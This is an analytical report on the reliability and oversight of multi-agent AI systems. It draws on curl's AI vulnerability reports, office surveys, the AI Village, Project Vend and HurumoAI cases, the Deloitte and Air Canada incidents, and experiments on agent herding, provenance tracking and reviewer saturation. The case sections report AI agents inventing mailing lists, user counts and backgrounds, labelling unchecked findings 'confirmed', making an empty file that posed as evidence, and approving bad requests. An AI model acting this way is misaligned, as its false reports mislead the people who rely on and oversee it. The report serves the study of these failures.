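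The maintainers then tried accepting no vulnerability reports for July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the result "fine": no emergency arose, and the team recovered. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. In September, a scanner from the AI company Anthropic found a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If the maintainers had still been refusing reports, this one would have waited along with all the minor ones.

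Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg says this doesn't reduce the work per report but may spread it among more people, though it also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were quick to classify as less than serious, so sorting reports by severity takes unusually little effort.

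#### What counts as a valid report

The share of valid reports depends heavily on what the maintainers count. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg published the verdicts. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. So 11% of the reports were valid if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15 to 16% in spring because the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

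An earlier scan by Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the team agreed with one of them. The model had applied the "confirmed" label itself, but a decision owner who reads it in a summary could easily think somebody else had checked.

Stenberg also describes detailed duplicate reports, in which separate people, probably using similar tools, report the same flaw. For curl this is mainly a nuisance, because the team tests each flaw anyway. The manager, however, could mistake similar duplicates for independent confirmation.

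curl's figures come from one project without a comparison group, and record the team's own verdicts, which nobody has systematically rechecked. They therefore can't show whether tired maintainers misjudged more reports. Stenberg also sells support for curl and has asked companies for more funding, so he has some interest in describing the burden. The reports come from separate people with AI tools, not from a team of interacting agents.

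### The workslop survey

Few offices keep records this detailed, so most evidence on memos, slides and reports comes from surveys. In September 2025, BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online about workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received some in the previous month, and that respondents estimated it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. It also reports that 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them.

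Each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with, or 1 hour 51 minutes in another of BetterUp's accounts. The researchers combined time and self-reported salaries to arrive at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 employees, this gives

$186 × 40% × 10,000 × 12 = $8.9 million a year.

The published figure is "over $9 million". The difference is probably due to rounding, since The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* gives the prevalence as 41%, which works out to $9.2 million. Several accounts call the $186 a cost per employee without mentioning that it applies only to affected employees. If it applied to every employee, the annual cost would be $22.3 million.

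A larger weakness of the calculation is that it doesn't estimate what people would have received without AI, as Collins (2025) objects in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*. Colleagues who send careless AI work might have sent careless work of their own. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) likewise notes that badly made memos and slides are much older than AI. Collins also points out that the survey asked only about bad AI work. Because it didn't ask how much time good AI work saved, it can't show whether AI made companies less productive.

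BetterUp reports that dealing with an incident took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, the employer lost those 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent with the AI, because somebody would have had to do the rest of the work anyway. Twenty minutes is 18% of the 1 hour 51 minutes, so counting only that part would reduce the $9 million to about $1.6 million, before adding the sender's time.

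The prevalence figure may be too high or too low. The question, which Collins reproduces, asked about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low quality or apparently careless. Some of that work may have been written by a colleague without AI. But respondents couldn't report workslop they had mistaken for good work. The supplier memo would not have counted, because the manager found it convincing.

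BetterUp sells coaching to companies (Entrepreneur, *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*), so it benefits if employers believe that their staff use AI badly. The survey doesn't separate work by one AI tool from work by several agents. It also covers a single point in time, and later coverage, such as The Next Web's, repeats its figures without a new sample. At curl, good AI reports replaced worthless ones about six months after the survey, so the survey's prevalence figure may no longer hold. Office work may have changed more slowly, though, because a memo can't be tested by running it.

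### Reports of "brain fry"

In a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers, 14% had "brain fry", a form of mental exhaustion from working with AI. Workers who closely oversaw AI had more information overload, and workers with brain fry reported making more errors.

This is the survey evidence most relevant to oversight saturation, but it doesn't establish that oversight causes overload. People in demanding jobs may supervise more AI and would feel overloaded anyway. Exhaustion could cause errors or result from them, or exhausted people could remember more of their mistakes. A better test would assign similar workers different amounts of AI output to supervise and count their errors independently.

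Self-reported errors are an especially weak measure here because the workers most affected by automation bias would have the fewest to report, having missed them. For example, the manager would have reported no error on the day she signed the memo.

BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though no obvious reason to exaggerate the strain. Its results also can't replace a study of multi-agent systems, because people who oversee AI closely may be watching one unreliable tool or coordinating several agents.

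### From workload to decisions

The logs and the surveys both support the claim that AI can shift work from the person who produces something to the person who has to deal with it. The logs are better evidence of how much work arrives and how long it waits, because they don't depend on memory. The surveys cover ordinary office work and record annoyance and fatigue, which logs would not contain.

Neither the field data nor the surveys directly measure whether people made worse decisions. A log records the same approval whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or a second, and a survey counts only the problems that respondents noticed. The revert rate comes closest, but it depends on somebody finding the fault later.

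A company could test whether volume harms judgement by giving a random sample of approved work to experts who have enough time and don't know the first verdict. If work approved in busy weeks contained more errors than work of similar difficulty approved in quiet weeks, that would be evidence of harm. A software company with thousands of pull requests could do this within a few months. The manufacturer makes too few acquisitions for this test, but it could use supplier contracts or credit checks, where it makes hundreds of smaller decisions a year.

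## Documented cases and the law on who answers

Individual cases sometimes show how a particular mistake passed from one agent to the next, or who had to answer for it, which logs and surveys rarely show. In three cases with several agents, the people who ran the agents published accounts of what went wrong. Two further cases each involve a single AI tool but show more about who has to answer for a mistake.

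### The contact list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, email account and memory, and the agents share files and a group chat that visitors can join. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event for 100 people in San Francisco. The organisers' account, AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, describes what happened:

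1. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up.
2. o3 told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look up the list. Instead of reporting that there was no list, Sonnet created an empty file whose name described it as an export of the 93 contacts.
3. All four agents searched for the missing contacts for four days. People repeatedly told them that the file had never existed, but they kept looking.
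4. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets.

The agents ran for two hours a day, so the search took about eight hours of each agent's time. The organisers write that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, but Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, write that a human stepped in to end the search. The event took place on 18 June with 23 guests.

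The empty file's matching name seemed to corroborate o3's message, but the file existed only because of that message. Opening it would have shown that it contained no names. A single agent could also have invented a list, but here a second agent produced what looked like separate evidence for it. Using models from different companies didn't help, because the agents all relied on the same false claim.

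True information did not always last as well. Another agent, Gemini, made artwork for the event, failed to share most of it and then forgot about it. The organisers are still trying to find out why some information stays in the agents' shared memory and some disappears. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* offers a partial explanation. Within a session, an agent can check a doubtful claim against its log of actions. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as true.

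Nobody had approved the list, and the only loss was the agents' time. The organisers mainly blame o3, which had also made up a budget and a phone. They add that the other agents tended to treat such claims as true and save them to memory. According to Reid and colleagues, the project later banned o3 after months of false information. The ban removed the main source of made-up claims but did not change the other agents' tendency to accept them.

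AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four later Claude agents in the same project tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

### An AI manager with the same blind spots

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company and its partner Andon Labs added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval.

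After Cash took over, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the entire sale. A company that tracked only discounts would have concluded that the new manager had solved the problem.

Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies over 800 approvals, or roughly 89% of the requests. Some requests may have been reasonable, so the high rate alone doesn't prove poor supervision. But Anthropic concluded that Cash had not helped much and might even have made things worse. It noted that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, though it did not test whether a manager built on another model would have done better. If the manufacturer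 added a sixth agent to check its five analysts, that agent could likewise share their weaknesses.

Claudius and Cash both approved a deal that could have broken the law. An engineer had asked Claudius to agree in advance on a fixed price for a large amount of onions in January, and Cash drafted terms. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The second agent's approval had added no protection, because neither agent took the law into account.

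Claudius also accepted a false vote count. During a vote on the CEO's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius counted these votes and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the company's actual CEO. The people running the project had to intervene to give the job back to Cash.

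Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night. In one exchange, they drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence" and celebrated business on four continents, although the shops were in San Francisco, New York and London. Anyone using the log to follow the shop's progress would have had to search through these messages for the sales figures.

The shop started to make money in the second phase, but Anthropic had also introduced newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, so the case can't show what the second agent contributed. Many customers were employees trying to trick the agents, so mistakes were probably more common than in an ordinary shop.

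People remained responsible for the most important steps. Claudius had no access to a payment system and had to ask a person before buying anything. Employees caught the onion contract and the false election. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, so it blames that training more than any single decision.

### A company staffed by agents

In June 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI for his podcast *Shell Game*. As he explains in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he was the only human in a company with two AI co-founders and three AI employees. The agents could phone, email and message him and one another.

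The agents built an app that people use, and the chief executive, an agent called Kyle Law, could find hundreds of investors and send them tailored emails within about 15 minutes. But the agents' progress reports were unreliable. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalls an agent phoning him with made-up claims that the company had done user testing and had 200 users.

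Ratliff estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that about 10% of statements were invented. Even a rate this low would be serious in a decision memo. If a recommendation relied on five statements, each with an independent 10% chance of being invented, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was.

The agents' memory made some fabrications permanent. Each agent had a document that recorded everything it had said and done. When Ratliff asked Kyle about its background, Kyle claimed to have gone to Stanford, and the document recorded the claim. Kyle later found it there and repeated it, which added another entry. An agent could record and repeat an invented sales figure in the same way, and a reader who found the figure in ten places might take it for a well-documented fact.

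The agents also created work for one another. One would mention a hiking trip, another would reply that it loved the trail, and each reply triggered more until the company ran out of credits on the platform that hosted the agents. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff describes a more serious example. When he logged in to the email of one agent, Megan, from his phone, she received a security alert. Megan called Kyle, and they decided that the company had been breached and told everyone to change their passwords. A person would probably have asked first whether a colleague had logged in.

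Supervision failed when Ratliff hired a human intern, Julia, who knew she would be working for AI agents, one of which, Megan, was her manager. When Julia said she had done a task, Megan responded approvingly and didn't insist on seeing the work, even when it couldn't find any. The agents sometimes forgot what they had asked her to do. After Julia had left, Megan contacted her about a public holiday that had been two weeks earlier, and the company ended up rehiring her.

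Ratliff paid Julia's wages and got less work than he wanted. He does not know whether she took advantage of the agents, because they had also told her things that weren't true and failed to send what they had promised. Julia had a manager at the company, but Ratliff had deliberately stayed in the background, so no human supervisor had seen what happened and nobody could say whether she or the agents were at fault.

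These accounts come from Ratliff, who needed material for a podcast and admits that before one of Kyle's interviews, he partly hoped it would go wrong for the sake of the story. He also warns in the *Clearer Thinking* interview that small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly change its behaviour. He says Anthropic has not published its full instructions for experiments such as the vending machine, so outsiders can't tell how much the instructions shaped the results. The same caution applies to his own agents, which he had told to play people at a start-up.

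### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Deloitte case involved generative AI in a consultant's report, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that several agents interacted. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the work as an "independent assurance review", so the report was meant to be a check.

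The final report came out on 4 July 2025. It cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). An academic outside both organisations noticed the problems and contacted a journalist. In an email that DEWR later released, a deputy secretary forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte, called the allegations serious and asked for a response by the end of the day. On 27 August, the department passed on another query about the report's case citations.

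Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that the refund was just over A$97,000 on a contract of about A$440,000, which is about 22% of the fee. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department on behalf of the Australian firm.

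Deloitte had issued the report under its own name, and it answered for the report by apologising and paying. It is much less clear who within Deloitte should have checked the references. The department blacked out many names in the correspondence it released, which protects employees' privacy but prevents the public from tracing responsibility to anyone within the firm. The department's own handling of the report didn't stop the errors before publication either.

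### Whether a company can blame its chatbot

A Canadian case directly addressed whether an AI tool could be responsible for its own actions. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow this. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule.

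In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for the passenger. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

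The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who loses money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. But the reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot worked, so a company would find it hard to avoid liability by replacing one chatbot with five agents.

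A German court has since held Google liable for errors in its AI-generated search summaries. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes on his blog, support the ruling. They argue that a company would be liable for mistakes by human writers, and that excusing mistakes by AI would reward companies for replacing those writers.

Both rulings concern false information given to people outside the company. In the supplier case, the agents misinformed the manufacturer's own manager, and the manufacturer itself lost money. There may be no outsider with a claim, so a rule that companies are responsible for their AI tools doesn't help the board decide what to do about the manager.

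### What the law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with oversight, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Advice on buying a supplier is not among them, but the manufacturer would have to comply if it used a similar team of agents to choose employees.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although the research on warnings showed that awareness alone may not be enough.

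Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who meets these conditions is less likely to leave a responsibility vacuum. However, the article does not limit how many outputs one person may oversee, so it does not specify whether one reviewer is enough for 96 memos a day. A court could decide that "support" includes enough time to review them.

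Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for an appropriate period of at least six months. The manufacturer's customer left a year after the purchase. If the company had kept its logs for only six months, it could no longer have traced when the contracts agent dropped the clause.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Companies do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 until then.

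Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do before deploying them, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks on whether that approval still works.

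The Singapore framework also recommends that organisations divide responsibilities among their leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and between themselves and their suppliers. This covers responsibility inside the organisation more fully than the Canadian ruling did. But a company can ignore these recommendations without breaking any law, whereas the duties in the AI Act will be legally binding once they apply.

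### Who answers inside the organisation

Some companies already assign agents to named people. Fortune (2026) describes a chart at the software company ClickUp that lists every agent and its owner. The owner must make sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information. The company's dashboard also shows what each run costs, which is $9 for one agent.

With such a chart, the manufacturer's board would have known whom to ask about the contracts agent. But the clause disappeared through an interaction between several agents. Unless someone also owns the process that connects the agents, each owner can truthfully say that their own agent worked as intended.

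The manager who signed the approval would still be the easiest person to blame. She risks becoming a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over, because a court can hold the company liable without asking whether she had time to read the reports. To discipline her fairly, the company would have to find that out itself.

### How much the cases can prove

These cases can't show how often such failures occur, because nobody has counted the similar projects in which nothing went wrong. Project Vend comes closest to showing a rate, since Anthropic gives numbers for both refused and approved requests. But Anthropic doesn't say how many approvals were mistakes, and the project's customers were unusually eager to cause mistakes.

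Published collections of failures have the same weakness. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, lists 35 notable AI failures from 2025. A list of notable failures leaves out minor ones and any that someone caught in time. Indicator also observes that it is not always obvious who is responsible, since an error may come from the training data, the developer or the user.

Who can see the work also affects whether a failure becomes public. The academic could check Deloitte's references because the government had published the report. Air Canada's mistake reached a tribunal because a customer lost money and complained. A company's memo about buying a supplier normally stays inside the company. If a reviewer quietly corrects the memo, or the purchase fails for several reasons at once, no outsider will learn that an agent dropped a clause.

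All three multi-agent cases were experiments by people who intended to publish the results, and none involved a manager relying on agents' advice for a costly decision. They also began in 2025, and more capable models have since replaced the ones they used. Newer agents may be less likely to invent a mailing list, but the cases don't show whether they would be better at questioning one that another agent invented.

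## Tests of measures against the failures

If the contracts agent in the supplier case dropped its objection because it had read four favourable reports, it should keep the objection when it can't see those reports. Testing a countermeasure therefore also tests the explanation behind it, which gains support if removing the suspected cause removes the failure. That support is weaker when a measure changes several things at once, as some of the measures below do.

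### Hiding first answers

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a test. After a team of agents failed at a task, each agent voted privately on the cause. The researchers changed only what the agents saw before voting. In one version, each agent wrote its own assessment and then voted. In another, it first read all the other agents' assessments. In a third, it could also question the other agents.

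The largest effects came from a simulated trading firm with 12 agents in which the researchers had planted faults. The table shows how often the verdict was right in 102 runs per model.

| Source of the verdict | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reading the whole record | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Votes after own assessment only | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Votes after reading all assessments | 36% | 34% | 54% |
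| Votes after reading and questioning | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Reading each other's assessments made the agents' verdicts much worse and made the agents agree more often. With the first two models, the 12 agents never voted unanimously when each relied only on its own assessment. After they read the others' assessments, the vote was unanimous in 55% and 43% of runs, respectively.

The trading records contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from the future, and most assessments mentioned it. After reading the assessments, many agents still voted for the culprit but also voted for the analyst that used the feed. That analyst received at least as many votes as the culprit. A press release mentioned in all five reports could draw attention away from a termination clause in the same way.

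On the two other benchmarks, reading the assessments also made agents agree more, but accuracy hardly changed. Neither benchmark had a false lead that nearly every agent noticed. Sharing views therefore reduced independence on every benchmark, but it seriously harmed accuracy only where something misleading stood out. The design may also have increased the harm, because agents read a summary that listed the suspects several agents had named, and the count gave an added suspect the same weight as the original one.

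Visible votes attract further votes in other settings too. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents couldn't see earlier votes and 67.8% when they could. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested moved away from their independent judgements once they saw others' recommendations. Neither result measures accuracy, since a popular answer can be right.

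An agent that yields to a majority may not have been persuaded. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), such agents still represent their original premise internally. But recovering an abandoned answer afterwards is difficult. In one attempt, researchers told agents which answer to report, then looked for the agents' own answers in the model's internal activity. Their method ranked the agent's own answer first in none of 1,000 cases. Saving each agent's answer before the discussion starts is much easier.

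Reid and colleagues recommend hiding other agents' answers at first and varying the order in which agents contribute. A company can do this and still let the agents talk afterwards. The manager would then see both the first drafts and the final ones, including any clause that disappeared in between. Discussion improved answers overall in the debates described earlier, although *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which debating was no more accurate than answering separately when the answers were combined in the same way.

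### Adding a dissenter

Reid and colleagues also suggest a devil's advocate, an agent told to argue against the group. Genuine dissent seems useful, since *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that discussion helps less when agents withhold their disagreement. But an agent told to object may do so without having found a problem. If it objects to every purchase, the manager learns something from its objection to this one only if the agent points to evidence she can check, such as the termination clause.

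An assigned objection could also do harm. In the experiment on people advised by three AIs, a dissenting adviser helped them keep correct answers but also made them reject good advice. The manager should at least know that the objection was assigned.

Telling agents to keep an open mind affects some models more than others. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated a jury with two models, running each set-up three times. With GPT-4o, jurors made an average of one vote change per run, with or without the instruction. With Llama-4-Scout, the instruction raised the average from 2 to 6. Removing the opening vote instead raised it from 2 to 3.3 with Llama-4-Scout but lowered it slightly with GPT-4o. Of the 18 runs, 17 ended without a verdict. The samples are tiny and a changed vote isn't necessarily a better one, but a company can't safely assume that an instruction that works on one model will work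 on another.

### Mixing models

Models from different companies still share many errors, as the comparison of 350 models showed, but they should share fewer than copies of one model do. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) cites researchers who argue for mixed teams on this basis. When *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested mixed teams directly, they occasionally beat the best team built on a single model, but in most cases mixing brought no improvement.

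*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a much worse result. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents got 33.7% right after debating, compared with 58.8% for an all-Qwen team. Agents in mixed teams adopted their peers' most common answer about as often as agents in single-model teams did.

The 25-point gap may reflect Llama's weaker arithmetic rather than any harm from variety. A fairer test would compare the mixed team with the average of an all-Qwen team and an all-Llama team. But a weaker partner can also make the stronger model's answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) found that debate could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning.

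*M3MAD-Bench* and *The Cost of Consensus* both used small models, so larger ones may do better. But AI Village used leading commercial models from more than one company, and its agents still spent four days looking for a made-up mailing list. Reid and colleagues conclude from that case that mixing models can weaken a chain of errors without preventing it.

The theory of agreement predicts this, because different models can still influence one another and read the same misleading source. In the trading experiment, by contrast, every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the team still did far better when its members voted separately. A company that can afford only one of the two measures should therefore probably hide the agents' first answers from one another, which doesn't require a second model.

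### Recording where claims came from

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims along a chain of five agents, each writing a concise summary for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking collection, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. In the baseline, agents passed on only text. In the other version, each agent received and returned a structured record of the claim, its source, its history, the evidence and whether anything supported it.

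| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept its meaning, same model throughout | 63% | 97% |
| Claim kept its meaning, five different models | 31% | 96% |
| Unsupported share of the text, same model throughout | 31% | 2% |
| Unsupported share of the text, five different models | 59% | 3% |

The five models in the mixed chains always worked in the same order, so the low figure for these chains doesn't show how mixing models performs in general. More than half of the loss occurred when the fourth agent, a Mistral model, took over.

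The improvement is large, but it has two possible causes. The record showed agents where a claim came from, and it also put the claim in its own field, which may have encouraged them to copy it unchanged. Cao and Dou did not test the same record format without the source information, so it isn't clear which change mattered. They also used small models and measured changes in meaning automatically.

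The record doesn't make a claim true either. If the accounts agent invented a sales figure, the figure would reach the manager intact, and she would benefit only if the memo still marked it as unsupported. The agents also didn't always return the full record. In the mixed chain, the Mistral model returned it only 64.6% of the time. Companies don't need to leave this to the agents, because ordinary software can copy a source from one form to the next.

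Records of sources also miss some falsehoods. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared a tracing rule with a direct assessment of what agents wrote into a shared memory. With Llama models, the rule missed 1,524 false statements and flagged 120 entries that asserted nothing false. An agent can repeat a falsehood without naming its source, or cite a false source to question it.

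Neither experiment tested false corroboration. Preventing it in the supplier case would require each report to name the original press release rather than the magazine or interview that repeated it. The orchestrator could then count one source instead of three.

### Repairing handoffs

Ma and colleagues tried to repair the simulated company workflows in which they had found failures. One agent diagnosed a failure from the record, another changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times, using a single model implementation.

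| Workflow | Runs with the targeted failure | Task result | Runs with other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 0 of 20 | All totals within the cap | 9 |
| Outage report | 0 of 20 | Report completed in all 20 | 8 |
| Discount | 3 of 20 | Email sent in all 20 | 12 |
| Restricted information | 0 of 20 | Question answered in all 20 | 1 |
| Contract review | 0 of 20 | Faulty contract escalated in all 20 | 0 |

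Two of the repairs are good evidence about what caused the failures. The repair for the outage report required an independent check of the evidence before an agent could record the official cause, and agents didn't blame the vendor in any run. This supports the earlier sign that reviewers went wrong mainly because they hadn't opened the records. The repair for restricted information passed the employee's access rights along with her question, and no confidential data reached her, so losing those rights at the handoff was probably an important cause of the leaks.

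Twenty runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If a repaired workflow still failed 10% of the time, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs. The original rates came from ten models that differed widely, so comparing those rates with the new results can't fully separate the effect of a repair from the effect of the choice of model. This matters most for the discount workflow, where 15% of emails were still wrong.

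New audits also produced 30 findings other than the targeted failures. Ma and colleagues classed 14 as related interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and two as leads without enough evidence. The repairs didn't necessarily cause these problems, since the auditor had also reported extra problems in many of the original runs. But a company that tracked only the targeted failure would have thought its workflows were much more reliable than they were.

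Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their travel example, a blank field for the departure airport makes the booking agent stop and ask. But in the discount workflow, extra fields about the approver did not reduce the number of wrong emails. Structured handoffs may help only if a blank field stops the process and the agent can't fill it with a guess.

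### Making someone answerable

To preserve accountability, Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity, so that the log can distinguish two copies of the same contracts agent. They also recommend linking each identity to a named owner and banning shared accounts for agents. The log should contain every action, handoff and intermediate draft, and what each agent inferred from the messages it received. Experimental evidence supports keeping complete records, which nearly doubled the accuracy of finding the faulty step. Reid and colleagues report no trial results for named owners or agent identities.

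*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, by the independent researcher Mamadou Seck, describes a system with the log and human approval built in. It divides a decision into nine kinds of step, including retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging the conclusion. A final check assigns the case to one of four levels. At the first two levels the system acts on its own, though a reviewer sees a sample of cases at the second. At the third and fourth it has to wait for a person.

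The log is hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry has a code, calculated from its content and the code before it:

code of entry i = SHA-256(code of entry i − 1, content of entry i).

SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes if any part of the input changes, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point. This would stop someone from adding the termination clause to the file undetected after the customer had left. The chain can't prove that the reasons in the log produced the decision.

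Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. He compared it with ReAct, set up as a single request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Plan-and-Solve, set up as two requests, one to plan and one to decide. The paper reports 10 correct answers for the system, 6 for ReAct and 5 for Plan-and-Solve, but its case-by-case table shows 9, 5 and 4. The gaps between the systems are the same in both sets of scores.

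Seck gives more weight to the fact that his system sent both of its errors in the table to human review, while the comparison systems' errors went through with no warning. But those systems had no evident way to request a review, so all their errors were bound to count as silent. The test also included no human reviewer, so it doesn't show whether a person would have caught the two errors.

The sample is also very small and covers one type of decision, and Seck chose cases that would expose the weaknesses his design addresses. His system took many more steps per case than the comparison systems, which could account for some of its advantage. Because the comparison systems consisted of one or two prompts, the test provides little evidence of how the design would compare with an ordinary team of agents.

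### Limiting and testing review

Reid and colleagues recommend countering oversight saturation by capping each reviewer's load according to the level of risk. The company would track how long items wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often they overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the cap, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The recommendation is based on arithmetic like that of the reviewer with time for 24 memos a day, not on a trial.

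Seck's experiment offers a small test of sorting by risk. The system sent seven of the 11 appeals to mandatory review, according to the case-by-case table (the text implies six), and those seven included both errors. Seven appeals chosen at random would have included both errors 38% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the sorting worked. The sorting also left the reviewer with most of her workload.

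The company can measure whether reviewers are still checking by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues also suggest having experts judge past decisions with plenty of time, then comparing their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal load. They recommend both methods but report no results from using them on reviewers of AI agents.

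The main difficulty is getting enough planted errors. If the reviewer of memos catches 18 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. Checking 20 memos at twenty minutes each takes her almost seven hours. Over a month of 20 working days, that is one memo a day, or about 4% of her working time. This seems a reasonable use of her time to learn whether the other checks are useful.

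The planted errors must resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who catches every wrong total may still miss a dropped clause. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which tends to make reviewers more watchful, so the measured catch rate could be higher than the rate without the test. Before anyone acts on the reviewed work, someone has to remove every planted error that the reviewer missed.

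### Delay, expense and lost output

The safeguards take time and computing power. Seck's system needed between five and eleven minutes for each demonstration case, while ReAct took a minute or less. A ten-minute delay matters little when a company is buying a supplier, but it is a long time for a customer waiting for a reply. In the trading experiment, separate assessments and votes used 14 to 23 times as much text as a single model reading the record. Letting the agents question one another raised this to roughly 80 to 110 times and produced worse verdicts than separate votes did.

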